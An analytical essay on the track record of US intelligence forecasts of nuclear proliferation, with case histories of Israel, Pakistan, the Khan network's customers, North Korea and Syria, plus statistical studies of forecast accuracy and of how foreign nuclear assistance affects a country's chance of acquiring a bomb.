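American intelligence then became less certain about part of what it had found. A report of 2 December 1960, described in Al Majalla's *How Israel deceived the US and built the bomb*, already listed a plutonium separation plant as part of the project. Burr and Cohen (2024), in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, found that every later American report they know of treated the plant's existence as an open question until the late 1960s. France's foreign minister had told Washington that the plutonium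 would go back to France. The plant was also underground, according to the Jewish Virtual Library, and the American scientists who visited Dimona in the 1960s never found it.

In January 1966, less than two years before Israel had its first weapons, analysts listed it among the countries that "might" build them. They expected India to build a bomb within a few years, but India did not test until 1974. Burr (2013), in *China May Have Helped Pakistan Nuclear Weapons Design, Newly Declassified Intelligence Indicates*, suspects that American experts were still arguing over what Dimona was for. In February 1967, Israeli sources told the embassy that Israel was six to eight weeks from a bomb. The State Department's intelligence office could neither prove nor disprove this but found some of the claims plausible.

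### Pakistan

After India's test, American analysts expected Pakistan to seek its own bomb. In August 1974 they thought it would not have one before 1980, and even then only with "extensive foreign assistance". They assumed Pakistan would use plutonium, because it had been trying since 1973 to buy a reprocessing plant from France. In December 1975 they gave 1978 as the earliest feasible date for a bomb if Pakistan had access to such a plant. These estimates appear in the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010).

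The December 1975 memorandum covers eight countries that might build a simple device, including Taiwan, South Korea, Argentina and Brazil. The analysts considered an enriched-uranium bomb only for South Africa. Of the eight, only South Africa and Pakistan went on to build bombs, and both began with enriched uranium. China's 1964 test had also surprised American analysts by using enriched uranium.

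By then A. Q. Khan had copied centrifuge designs at Urenco in the Netherlands, where the authorities already suspected him of spying. *Maintain Impediments* (Burr 2019) notes that the United States had been working with the Dutch, British and West Germans since 1960 to keep this technology secret. In 1974 American analysts had thought it "highly unlikely" that a country could start a centrifuge programme without being detected, but they had not considered that detection might come too late.

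In April 1978, when Khan's purchasing was already well advanced, the CIA wrote that "even a very crude Pakistani nuclear device is probably many years away". France was about to cancel the reprocessing plant, and the analysts thought the odds of any explosive programme would drop sharply without it. They described Pakistan's technical skills as "rudimentary". They also wrongly believed that its new ruler, General Zia, gave the bomb a lower priority than his predecessor had.

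Later that year British customs officials noticed a pattern of suspicious purchases. Khan's agents were buying high-frequency inverters, which supply the current that centrifuges need, from an American firm's British operations. A British diplomatic protest in November 1978 was too weak and came too late, according to the Wilson Center, and Pakistani engineers soon learned to make inverters themselves. In December the CIA reported that the purchasing network was "more extensive and sophisticated than previously indicated".

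The forecasts now erred in the other direction, overestimating Pakistan's progress. In January 1979 American analysts expected Pakistan to have one plutonium device by 1982 and to test a uranium bomb by 1983 or, more likely, 1984. Nonproarchive's *Page 135 from FCO 372113* (2023) summarises a British file from 1978 that gives 1981 as the earliest date by which Pakistan could have enough material for a single device. In July 1982 the Americans thought that Pakistan could have 10 to 20 weapons by the end of 1986, half of them using plutonium. The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* reports that they had detected a surge in secret Pakistani buying around the same time. This surge may have encouraged the high figures. Burr calls the 1982 forecast highly exaggerated. By his account Pakistan barely had one weapon in 1987, and had none that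 a fighter jet could deliver until 1995.

The January 1979 warning shows one reason for the overshoot. The analysts believed that Pakistan had probably acquired all the designs, plans and expertise critical for running its centrifuge plant, but Khan lacked the Dutch designs that kept centrifuges from vibrating until they crashed. His engineers had to solve that problem on their own.

In April 1978, analysts judged that Pakistan's weaknesses increased the odds against a bomb for perhaps a decade or longer. They ignored centrifuges entirely, but if Burr is right that the first weapon came in 1987, their forecast was closer than the one made in January 1979, and discovering the theft had made the forecast less accurate. That conclusion depends heavily on when Pakistan got the bomb. Most scholars treat it as a covert nuclear power from 1990, while *Pakistan's Nuclear Program* argues for perhaps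 as early as 1979. Pakistan did not explode a bomb until 1998, but Pakistani accounts describe a successful trial in 1983 of a bomb's explosives, without the fissile core. If that trial counts, the January 1979 forecast looks much better.

China's help was harder to detect than Khan's purchases. In September 1976, Khan came to Beijing for Mao's funeral and briefed senior Chinese nuclear officials on the centrifuges. Unredacted's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (2009) reports that Pakistan eventually helped China build an enrichment plant at Hanzhong, and that China supplied Pakistan with uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin. American officials were watching for help with plutonium, and in August 1978 the State Department found it credible that China would not help Pakistan with reprocessing.

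By December 1979 the CIA suspected that China and Pakistan were sharing weapons information, but it was unsure how much. In January 1983 it thought China might have given Pakistan "a fairly comprehensive package of proven nuclear weapon design information". The 1982 forecast proved too high even though Pakistan had more help than the Americans had confirmed, including weapons-grade uranium from China.

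### The Khan network's customers

In July 1979 CIA analysts speculated that Pakistan might share nuclear technology with Saudi Arabia, Libya or Iraq. They were right about Libya, but the first large deliveries came 18 years later. Their list did not include Iran or North Korea.

Libya received more from Khan than either of the others. From 1997 his network delivered 20 complete centrifuges, parts for about 200 more and some uranium hexafluoride. Libya ordered another 10,000 machines of a better type, and around the start of 2002 it received documents for a Chinese weapon design. Muammar Gaddafi gave up the programme in December 2003, two months after American and British officials intercepted a shipload of centrifuge parts. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) learned that Libya had completed one small cascade of nine centrifuges and had never enriched any uranium.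 Libyan officials told them that nobody in the country was competent to evaluate the weapon design.

The CIA had judged Libya well in February 1985. Burr quotes its view that the programme suffered from "serious deficiencies", including poor leadership, no coherent planning and a shortage of trained people. The analysts thought it highly unlikely that Libya would have a nuclear weapon within ten years. That forecast ran only to 1995, before Khan's large deliveries, so it did not cover what Libya would do with them. But the weaknesses the analysts had identified were still there in 2003, when much of the equipment was not working or was still in its crates. Libya had made almost no progress after six years of help, though it might have done better with another decade and the full order of 10,000 machines.

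Iran bought centrifuge drawings and sample parts from the network in 1987, and more parts in the mid-1990s. In July 1991 American analysts correctly thought that Iran was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon within the next decade. An exile group publicly revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. In a 2007 estimate, whose main findings the US government published, analysts thought Iran would probably be able to make enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb between 2010 and 2015. By late 2013 American officials believed that it could do so within two or three months if it chose. When Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants in June 2025, Iran had a large stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade, but no known weapon. The forecast of Iran's capability was good, but nobody could tell from it whether Iran would build a bomb.

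North Korea had its own plutonium programme before Khan helped it with centrifuges. According to Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's president, Khan sent the country nearly two dozen of them. In July 1991 American analysts expected North Korea to have a nuclear device within two to five years, which Burr considers too early. It did not test one until October 2006, but it may have built one years before, so outsiders cannot measure the error exactly.

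In October 2002 Washington accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. The following month the CIA told Congress that the North was building a plant that could make enough uranium for two or more weapons a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade. By 2007 intelligence officials had become less confident that the programme had reached production scale. In November 2010 North Korea showed three visitors from Stanford University a modern enrichment hall at Yongbyon. One of them, Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, had expected a few small groups of centrifuges, but his hosts told him that the hall contained 2,000.

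The North Koreans said they had started building the hall in April 2009, the month they expelled international inspectors from Yongbyon. Hecker doubted that anyone could have done all this in 19 months without earlier work at another site. If he was right, the warning of 2002 may have been closer to the truth than the hall's date suggests. American agencies had noticed the transfer from Pakistan but could not establish how much progress the North Koreans had made with it. Although the hall stood at the country's most closely watched nuclear site, outsiders learned what was inside only when the North Koreans let them in.

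### Syria's reactor

North Korea was also a supplier. It helped Syria build a plutonium-producing reactor near the Euphrates, which Israel bombed in September 2007. American intelligence officials told reporters in April 2008 that they had seen signs of nuclear cooperation between North Korea and Syria since the late 1990s but had not known what the project was. Syria began construction in about 2001. By 2005 the Americans had found a large, unexplained building in the desert, and in spring 2007 they obtained photographs from inside it. These showed a reactor like the one at Yongbyon. The Syrian reactor was nearly complete by then.

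Syria hid the reactor's outline behind light walls and a false roof, and the site had none of the air defences or visible security that usually surround a nuclear plant. Satellite images therefore showed little that identified the building as a reactor, although analysts knew about it and about the North Korean contacts. The officials were confident that it was a reactor but had little confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, because they had found no reprocessing plant. Israel's reprocessing plant at Dimona had escaped detection, so not seeing one in the photographs was weak evidence that Syria had none. The bombing ended the project before anyone could find out how soon Syria might have had plutonium, or what it would have done with it.

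### Did forecasters miss the transfer, its effect or the recipient's skill?

| Recipient | Main foreign help | When American agencies noticed | Forecast | What happened | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Soviet help with enrichment plant and weapons, 1957–60 | Largely at the time | 1963: test in late 1964 or 1965; 1964: after the end of the year | Uranium bomb, October 1964 | Effect of the plant and Chinese skill |
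| Israel | French reactor and reprocessing plant, from 1957 | Late 1960 | 1960: plutonium in 1963–64; 1966: "might" build a bomb | Weapon by mid-1967 | Transfer |
| Pakistan | Stolen centrifuge designs; Chinese uranium and bomb design | Centrifuges in 1978; Chinese help suspected by 1979 | 1978: many years away; 1979: uranium test in 1983–84 | First weapon about 1987, test in 1998 | Transfer, then Pakistani skill |
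| Libya | Centrifuges and bomb design, 1997–2003 | By 2000 | 1985: highly unlikely within ten years | No weapon | None in the 1985 forecast |
| Iran | Centrifuge drawings and parts, from 1987 | Public exposure of Natanz in 2002 | 1991: unlikely within ten years | No weapon in that time | None in the date |
| North Korea | Centrifuges from Pakistan | By 2002 | 1991: device in two to five years; 2002: uranium plant perhaps by mid-decade | Test in 2006; enrichment hall seen in 2010 | Pace and scale |
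| Syria | North Korean help with a reactor, to 2007 | Reactor identified in 2007 | No public date | Israel destroyed it | Transfer |

Forecasters most clearly missed the transfer in Israel, Pakistan and Syria. They noticed it nearly three years after construction began at Dimona, about six years after construction began in Syria, and about three years after Khan's theft in Pakistan's case. Even when analysts knew about a transfer, their forecasts could be wrong. American analysts knew about Lanzhou early on but expected its uranium several years later than it came. After they learned about Pakistan's centrifuges, they expected a bomb too soon, at least by Burr's dating.

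Both errors came from misjudging the recipient's skill, but in opposite directions. The analysts underrated China's ability to finish what the Soviets had started. With Pakistan, they first doubted its engineers and then assumed that having drawings and parts meant being able to run a plant. They judged Libya better because they asked whether anyone there could plan, manage and staff a programme, which they could answer without knowing what Khan would later deliver. That question would not have been a reliable test on its own, since the CIA also described Pakistan's skills as rudimentary, and Pakistan got its bomb.

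The effect of a transfer is hard to separate from the skill of the people who receive it. Lanzhou helped China because Chinese engineers could complete it, while similar help would have done little for Libya. But forecasters didn't need to judge anyone's skill to consider which routes to a bomb a transfer had opened. Foreign technology had opened a route to enriched uranium in both China and Pakistan, yet analysts spent years estimating when each would have a plutonium bomb. Adding up the remaining steps on one route gives no warning if the recipient is taking another. The analysts would have needed to estimate the time for both routes and give more weight to the faster one.

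These verdicts rest on a small and uneven set of documents. Large parts of the estimates on Israel and Pakistan are still secret, and they might contain better forecasts than the published parts. Hedges also make some estimates hard to score. In a July 1963 estimate, analysts said they could not exclude a Chinese test "at any time", because China might have a reactor they had not found. The same estimate hedged about how China's leaders might behave once they had the bomb. Richard Ewing, a State Department official, complained that the purpose of this second hedge was to let the agencies say afterwards that "we warned that it might".

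## How accurate are nuclear forecasts overall, and does foreign help make them worse?

Historians have closely studied the Soviet, Chinese, Israeli and Pakistani bombs, partly because American analysts misjudged them, so these cases may make nuclear forecasting look worse than it is. Several researchers have instead scored large sets of forecasts, including many about countries that never built a bomb. Their estimates of accuracy range from well over 90 percent to less than half, largely because they counted different things.

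### Who wanted the bomb, 1957 to 1966

In *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, Miller (2021) scored judgements about other countries' nuclear intentions in seven US estimates from 1957 to 1966. The judgements normally covered the next ten years. A judgement was correct if the analysts gave an event more than even odds and it happened, or less than even odds and it did not. Miller excluded 54 judgements that relied on words such as "could" or "might", because their accuracy could not be scored. Of the remaining 199, 78 percent were correct.

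That average hides a sharp change around 1960. The table follows from figures in Miller's online appendix.

| Estimates | Said a country would seek weapons | False alarms | Said it would not | Misses | Share correct | Share correct if always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–58 | 32 | 18 | 11 | 4 | 49% | 58% |
| 1960–66 | 51 | 8 | 105 | 13 | 87% | 64% |

In the 1950s, the analysts would have done better by answering "no" every time. They were too suspicious of friendly industrial countries, and wrongly thought at least twice each that Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany wanted the bomb. Events they treated as certain happened only 43 percent of the time. In the 1960s such events happened 94 percent of the time, but the analysts were still a little too sure about what would not happen, since three of the 35 events they gave no chance occurred.

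Miller thinks the agencies learned from their early failures. An internal review of the 1958 estimate found too little reporting on the politics of nuclear decisions, and the State Department asked its missions for more. The best evidence of learning is that accuracy then rose most for the countries that the agencies had made intelligence targets in 1958. The Brier score for forecasts about those countries, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, fell from 0.52 to 0.065. A perfect forecaster scores zero, and one who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The improvement for other countries was small enough to be chance.

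Reconnaissance satellites explain less. The early ones mostly photographed other countries, such as China, India and Israel. The analysts had assessed only two of the countries the satellites concentrated on, China and Israel, both before and after 1958. Their judgements of China improved and those of Israel got worse.

China and Israel are also the two countries in the sample that were getting large-scale foreign help towards a bomb. The analysts judged them correctly 22 times out of 26, or 85 percent, compared with 79 percent for the other countries. On this evidence foreign help did not make forecasts worse, but the question was easy for China, whose leaders plainly wanted a bomb. The analysts could be right about that and still misjudge what the Soviet-built plant at Lanzhou would produce. Miller's rule on vague words also excludes some of the most interesting failures. For example, it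 would not count the January 1966 judgement that Israel "might" build weapons as an error.

### Too many nuclear states, too little progress

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy 2004) traces the warning to a study by Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, which listed eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973. Two of them, China and Israel, had done so by then. McNamara's table put Canada one or two years from a first test, well ahead of India and Japan, but rated Canada's motivation "very low".

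Official intelligence estimates were often too high as well. In *Predicting Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Schneider (2020) compared 12 declassified US assessments of worldwide proliferation from 1957 to 1991 with what happened. None was right about every country. Eight strongly overestimated how many states would seek or acquire weapons, three, all from the 1960s, slightly underestimated it, and in the remaining one the errors cancelled out.

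Schneider argues that when analysts had little evidence of what a government wanted, they relied on what it could build. In a 1985 review, the National Intelligence Council, which approves such estimates, made the same complaint about "straight-line projections" of when a country could have enough fissile material. Most countries that start towards a bomb do not finish. Schneider counts about 35 that have taken some step towards one, of which only ten ended up with an arsenal.

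Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, also found that most forecasts since the start of the Cold War had been too pessimistic, and that independent experts did worse than intelligence agencies. Pelopidas (2011), in *The Oracles of Proliferation*, argues that American experts have maintained a biased reading of this history. Some forecasts may have proved wrong because people believed them and acted to prevent proliferation. Alarm in Washington in 1965 and 1974 helped to produce the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the export rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which made further proliferation less likely. Schneider reports the same results after controlling for this effect, though nobody can observe how many states would have acquired nuclear weapons without those policies.

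*Misunderestimation* (2006), an early version of Montgomery and Adam Mount's 2014 article *Misestimation*, looks at individual programmes. It covers 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons, and finds that the United States overestimated their progress much more often than it underestimated it or got it right. According to Koch's *Weapons grade*, a 2010 magazine report on Montgomery's research, there were nine overestimates, including Libya, North Korea and Iran. Montgomery and Mount think the main cause was existing policy, which biased the analysis, and that the agencies' culture and organisation contributed less.

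North Korea was one of Montgomery's main examples. American warnings about its uranium enrichment became more ominous in the early 2000s, just as the Bush administration hardened its policy. Montgomery considered the warnings dubious in 2010, but that November the North Koreans showed Hecker their enrichment hall. The CIA's dates may still have been too early, but within months it had become much harder to call the warning an overestimate. A count of nine out of 16 is sensitive to one or two such reversals.

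Alex Bollfrass reached nearly the opposite result in a 2017 Princeton dissertation. He used government archives and declassification requests to compare how well American, British, West German and East German intelligence tracked nuclear programmes during the Cold War. In Good Authority, he reports that the American and British assessments were correct well over 90 percent of the time, while continental European agencies were wrong in half of theirs. He also found that underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. He treats the exaggeration of Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war as a major exception.

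Schneider and Bollfrass disagree partly because they scored different things. Schneider scored forecasts of which states would go nuclear. Bollfrass also scored judgements about what states had already done or were doing at the time, and the underestimates he found concern a programme's progress. The same forecaster can easily overestimate how many states will get the bomb and underestimate the ones that do. Suppose an analyst gives each of 20 countries a 20 percent chance of getting a bomb within ten years. That implies four new nuclear states. If only two appear, the analyst has predicted twice as many as there were, yet gave far too low a chance to both countries that succeeded.

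Measured accuracy also depends on what is counted. Miller also scored a 1974 estimate and found 89 percent of its judgements correct, while Schneider counts the same estimate among the overpredictions. Both can be right. When an estimate also covers many countries with no interest in a bomb, a few false alarms barely lower its share of correct judgements, but they can double the number of new nuclear states it forecasts.

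None of this fully reconciles Bollfrass's findings with those of Montgomery and Mount, who also studied how far programmes had progressed. Montgomery and Mount classified countries, while Bollfrass calculated rates across assessments, so a country such as Pakistan, whose progress American analysts underrated until 1978 and then overrated, could push the two counts in different directions. Several scholars found overprediction of new nuclear states in different sets of documents, which makes that finding firmer than the claim that agencies usually underrate active programmes, which depends mostly on Bollfrass.

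### How a forecaster can be 98 percent right and miss every jump

Suppose two analysts forecast, once a year for ten years, whether foreign help will cause a sudden jump in nuclear capability in each of 20 countries. Each analyst makes 200 forecasts, and a jump occurs in four of the 200 cases. The first analyst always predicts "no jump" and is right 98 percent of the time, but never gives a warning. The second warns 13 times, catching three of the four jumps and raising ten false alarms. Only the second analyst is worth consulting, despite being right less often, at 94.5 percent.

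Something close to this happened in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023), which tested forecasts that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997. In both years, forecasters estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and confirm it with a nuclear test within 5, 10 and 25 years. By 2022 three countries had done so: India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. The table counts every forecaster's answer separately, so those three countries account for all 180 answers in the "Events" column.

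| Forecaster | Judgements | Events | Caught | False alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented analyst who always says "no" | 200 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 98% |
| Invented analyst who warns 13 times | 200 | 4 | 3 | 10 | 94.5% |
| Tetlock's non-experts | 1,794 | 111 | 46 | 37 | 94.3% |
| Always "no" to the same questions | 1,794 | 111 | 0 | 0 | 93.8% |
| Tetlock's proliferation experts | 858 | 69 | 51 | 15 | 96.2% |
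| Always "no" to the same questions | 858 | 69 | 0 | 0 | 92.0% |

The non-experts were right 94 percent of the time, but that was only nine more correct answers than someone who always said "no" would have given, and they missed 59 percent of the events. The experts missed 26 percent, yet their overall score was only two percentage points higher, so the share of correct answers almost hides a large difference in skill. One expert wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested in 2006, nine years after the forecast.

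These forecasters also made both errors that the other studies disagree about. On average they overestimated the risk of proliferation, non-experts more than experts, and they failed to foresee many of the cases that occurred. The evidence for expert skill is thin, however, because only four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 counted as experts, and most of them spent about an hour on the whole set of questions.

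The problem is more serious for Bollfrass's figure of over 90 percent than for Miller's results. More than a third of the judgements in Miller's results concerned countries that were seeking weapons, so always saying "no" would have scored only 63 percent. To judge how well American and British agencies foresaw sudden capability gains, a forecaster would need to know how many gains there were and how many the agencies predicted.

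### Are programmes that import more harder to judge?

Bollfrass found that intelligence agencies typically judged import-heavy programmes less accurately than others. He calls this counterintuitive, since international supply chains should be easier to track. Orders, shipping papers and information from suppliers did expose Libya's purchases from Khan in 2003. But British and American intelligence had also watched Khan when he was buying for Pakistan, and they still underestimated Pakistan's progress.

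One possible reason is that a purchase is much stronger evidence of what a country wants than of what it can do. The Pakistani forecasts showed that analysts can err by overlooking foreign equipment or by assuming that it works. Koch reports that Montgomery compares the parts countries get through secret nuclear assistance unfavourably with what a used-car salesman sells, and notes that Libya and Iraq failed despite plenty of help. Bollfrass's finding could reflect both kinds of error, so forecasters cannot tell from it whether imports should make their predicted date earlier or later.

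Inspection may affect forecast accuracy more than trade does. Bollfrass also found that agencies tended to do better where the IAEA had stricter inspection rules, because inspectors make secret work harder to hide even when they are only checking the accounts of declared plants. Inspectors often come with a reactor bought openly, but not with smuggled centrifuges. If secret imports account for most of the errors, the difficulty lies in checking equipment after it arrives, and counting imports would be a poor way to judge how uncertain a forecast should be.

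The link between foreign help and forecasting errors could also reflect which countries relied on imports. From the 1970s, most of the states that worried American officials were developing countries in the Middle East, Asia and Latin America. Schneider notes that the United States usually had no troops there and few close ties to the governments, which made it hard to recruit human sources. Many of these states also depended on foreign equipment. American analysts might have misjudged these states just as badly if the states had built everything themselves.

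Miller's data allow a limited test of whether foreign help makes forecasts worse. After controlling for alliances, disputes and other differences, Miller found that forecasts were about three percentage points more accurate for countries with a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, the usual framework for American civilian nuclear exports. That difference is well within the margin of error. Forecasts were nearly ten points more accurate for countries with a power reactor running or under construction, though the evidence for this is weak. Bollfrass, by contrast, found that agencies were more likely to mischaracterise programmes that produced nuclear energy. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because Miller scored judgements about intentions before 1967, while Bollfrass covered more of the Cold War and more kinds of judgement. But together they make it harder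 to argue that foreign technology confuses analysts in general.

Bollfrass's finding about imports therefore justifies little more than widening the range of dates for a country that relies on foreign suppliers. His summary doesn't say how large the effect is. Few countries have run import-heavy weapons programmes, and repeated assessments of the same programme tend to repeat the same mistake, so errors about two or three countries could account for much of the pattern.

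The January 1966 estimate is a rare forecast in which analysts explicitly included foreign help. They named Pakistan, Egypt and South Africa as the countries most likely, after India, to want nuclear weapons in the next decade, and thought all three would need "substantial outside help". Lavoy's account makes it possible to check the forecast roughly. Egypt asked the Soviet Union and China for weapons, but both refused and it gave up. South Africa was much more capable than the analysts had thought and built six bombs. Pakistan did rely on outside help. The analysts were right that Pakistan would need help, but a reader in 1966 could not have learned from the forecast who would provide it or when.

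## How often does foreign help lead to a bomb, and how long does it take?

The 1966 judgement was that Pakistan would need outside help. Kroenig compiled the best data on what usually happens to countries that get it. He looked for every country that received sensitive nuclear assistance between 1945 and 2000, required at least two sources for each case, and found twelve. Three of them had nuclear weapons by 2000, and a fourth, North Korea, tested one in 2006.

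### Twelve recipients, four bombs

| Recipient | First help | Supplier | Help with | First weapon | Years from first help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1958 | Soviet Union | Reprocessing, enrichment | 1964 | 6 |
| Israel | 1959 | France | Reprocessing, weapon design | 1967 | 8 |
| Japan | 1971 | France | Reprocessing | None | |
| Pakistan | 1974 | France, China | Reprocessing, enrichment, weapon design | 1990 | 16 |
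| Taiwan | 1975 | France | Reprocessing | None | |
| Iraq | 1976 | Italy | Reprocessing | None | |
| Brazil | 1979 | Germany | Reprocessing, enrichment | None | |
| Egypt | 1980 | France | Reprocessing | None | |
| Iran | 1984 | China, Pakistan | Reprocessing, enrichment | None | |
| Algeria | 1986 | China | Reprocessing | None | |
| Libya | 1997 | Pakistan | Reprocessing, enrichment, weapon design | None | |
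| North Korea | 1997 | Pakistan | Reprocessing, enrichment | 2006 | 9 |

Four in twelve is 33 percent. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10 to 65 percent, even if the sample were random.

North Korea probably doesn't belong among the successes. Koch reports that even before Pakistan's centrifuges arrived, American intelligence thought the country was on track to make a few bombs, probably from plutonium. Its first bomb therefore most likely used plutonium and didn't depend on the centrifuges. Kroenig also lists Pakistani help with reprocessing, which could have mattered, but the centrifuge transfers are better documented. Without North Korea, the base rate is three in twelve, or 25 percent.

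Pakistan's 16 years are just as doubtful. They are counted from the start of French help with a reprocessing plant, but France cancelled the plant before it was finished, and Pakistan's bomb used enriched uranium rather than plutonium. Counting instead from 1981, when by Kroenig's account China began supplying uranium, enrichment technology and a weapon design, the delay is nine years. If Burr is right that Pakistan had its first weapon in about 1987, the delay is about six years.

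Kroenig also records help as yes or no, although the amounts differed greatly. A few hot cells, which are shielded rooms for handling used fuel, count the same as a complete plant. He lists Egypt as a recipient, but in the same article he uses it as an example of a country that suppliers turned away. He also writes that Iraq and Taiwan received little. If those three had too little help to count, the rate rises to four in nine. Japan had plenty of help but never tried to build a bomb, so we can't learn from its case whether help works for a country that wants one.

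Kroenig counts only help from a supplier state, so his data leave out theft. The Soviet Union therefore counts as having succeeded without help, despite Fuchs's spying, which makes outside technology look less useful than it was. Pakistan's bomb counts as a success for French and Chinese help, although its centrifuges came largely from designs stolen from Urenco, and this makes state help look more useful than it was. Adding the Soviet case to make five in thirteen wouldn't fix the problem, because nobody has a list of countries that stole nuclear designs and failed to build a bomb with them. Kroenig thinks secret transfers between states usually come to light within a few years, so his list of those should be missing few cases.

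### The hazard model

The count can't separate the effect of help from everything else the recipients had in common. Kroenig therefore used a Cox proportional-hazards model. The hazard here is a country's yearly chance of getting its first nuclear weapon. All countries share a baseline hazard, which can rise and fall over time, and each characteristic of a country multiplies it by a fixed amount:

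hazard = baseline hazard × e^(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Each x is a characteristic, such as having received help (1 for yes, 0 for no). Each b is a coefficient, and e is about 2.718.

To find the coefficients, a researcher takes each acquisition in turn and compares the country that got the bomb with all those that could have got it at that point. Suppose 100 countries have no bomb, two of them have had help, and one of those two now gets the bomb. If help makes no difference, the chance that it would be this country was 1 in 100. If help multiplies the hazard by eight, the two helped countries have a weight of eight each and the other 98 have a weight of one, so the chance was 8 in 114, or 7 percent. The researcher chooses the coefficients that make the whole set of real acquisitions most likely.

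Kroenig did this four ways. The ranges in the table follow from his standard errors.

| Comparison | Countries | Coefficient for help | Hazard multiplied by | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help alone | 156 | 3.323 | 28 | 4.3 to 179 |
| With control variables | 156 | 2.093 | 8.1 | 2.3 to 28 |
| Only countries with a weapons programme | 18 | 1.478 | 4.4 | 1.1 to 17 |
| Matched sample | 48 | 2.552 | 12.8 | 1.7 to 96 |

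Controlling for income, industry, rivalries, nuclear-armed allies, democracy and trade lowers the hazard ratio from 28 to 8.1 (e^2.093). A hazard 8.1 times as high is an increase of 711 percent, which is Kroenig's headline result. Among the 18 countries with weapons programmes, the increase is 338 percent. This figure is more useful for forecasting a country already known to want a bomb, but its uncertainty range extends almost to no effect.

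The 711 percent increase applies to a very small number. If a country without help has a 0.1 percent chance of getting a bomb each year, help raises that to about 0.8 percent, or just under 8 percent over a decade. The actual rate among recipients was higher. Three of the twelve got a bomb, over a combined total of about 185 years, counting each country from its first help until it got a bomb or until the end of 2000. That is 1.6 percent a year, or 15 percent over a decade. Part of the gap is because recipients were also unusually industrial and had more enemies.

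All four recipients that acquired a bomb did so within 16 years of first receiving help. By the end of 2025, the other eight had gone between 28 and 54 years without one. A forecaster should therefore put most of the probability in the early years and lower it if no bomb appears, rather than assume a constant yearly rate.

Industrial capacity mattered more than foreign help in Kroenig's results. Some countries made their own steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity. Their hazard of acquiring a bomb was about thirty times that of other countries. A large, poor country can meet both conditions, so they measure total industrial capacity more than wealth.

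### How far the result can be trusted

The result held when Kroenig used other dates for the first weapons, left out control variables one at a time, or dropped any one of China, Israel and Pakistan. Help was also statistically significant in every version of two earlier proliferation models by other scholars when he added it to them. But the effect was no longer significant if he dropped any two of the three countries. He says in a note that this is unsurprising, since only one success with help would then remain. It is still a serious weakness, because the estimated effect depends mainly on three of only nine acquisitions by 2000.

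Pakistan is the most doubtful of the three cases. If it succeeded mainly because of the stolen designs, as a reader of Dennis might suspect, it belongs among the countries that succeeded without state help. Moving it to that group would weaken the result more than dropping it from the data, and Kroenig doesn't report testing this.

Other researchers have not consistently reproduced the finding. *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (Hymans, 2011) reports that Philipp Bleek, who also used hazard models, found no support for it. With so few acquisitions to study, different choices about dates and controls could easily change the result.

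Another problem is that suppliers did not choose recipients at random. They tended to help countries that were already more likely to get a bomb. In Kroenig's data, 75 percent of the observations of countries that had received help were above the industrial threshold, compared with 23 percent of the rest, and 76 percent had an enduring rival, compared with 27 percent of the rest.

Kroenig dealt with this by matching each observation of a country with help to the most similar observation of a country without it, which nearly eliminated those differences. The estimated effect grew from 8.1 times to 12.8 times. (Kroenig describes the larger figure as an increase of more than 1,200 percent, but his coefficient gives about 1,180 percent.) But matching can only balance factors that someone has measured, and nobody has a yearly score for how badly a government wanted the bomb or how good its engineers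 were. A determined government is likely to look harder for foreign help and to work harder on its own program.

Suppliers may also know more about a recipient's engineers than outside researchers do. *Scientific intelligence, nuclear assistance, and bargaining* presents a formal model in which help shortens the time to a bomb but also lets the supplier learn how competent the recipient is. If real suppliers learn this way and then give more help to more competent recipients, some of the apparent effect of help is due to the recipients' skill.

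The date of the help is another reason for doubt, because both countries that first received it before 1970 got the bomb, but only two of the ten that first received it later did. Weapons projects in general have also succeeded less often since 1970. In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans (2013) counted 17 projects that began with a clear decision by top leaders to build a bomb. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten begun since then have succeeded, and they took about 17 years.

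On these figures, recipients did no better than weapons projects of the same period. The comparison is a little unfair to recipients, because some, like Japan, were not trying to build a bomb. The perfect early record may also depend partly on how Hymans defined a project. Yugoslavia had a suspicious programme from the late 1940s and never built a bomb, so he cannot have counted it as an early project. Even so, a forecaster assessing a country that received help after 1970 should have started with a probability nearer to two in ten than to four in twelve, and nearer to one in ten if the help North Korea received contributed nothing.

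### Can help slow a programme down?

Montgomery's argument that foreign help can slow a programme rests partly on the incomplete centrifuge plans that Khan stole and partly on what technology transfer researchers call absorptive capacity, the ability of a recipient's organisations to learn from what they get. Suppliers often cannot or will not pass on their tacit knowledge, and a country may then learn to run a plant that somebody else has built, but not to build or repair one. According to Hymans, Montgomery found statistical signs that weak absorptive capacity limits nuclear transfers too.

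Kroenig accepts that tacit knowledge matters but draws the opposite conclusion, that its importance makes a supplier that sends its own technicians more dangerous. The two views can both be right because they concern different kinds of transfer. The Chinese technicians in Pakistan could teach Pakistani staff, but Libya received many of its centrifuges in crates.
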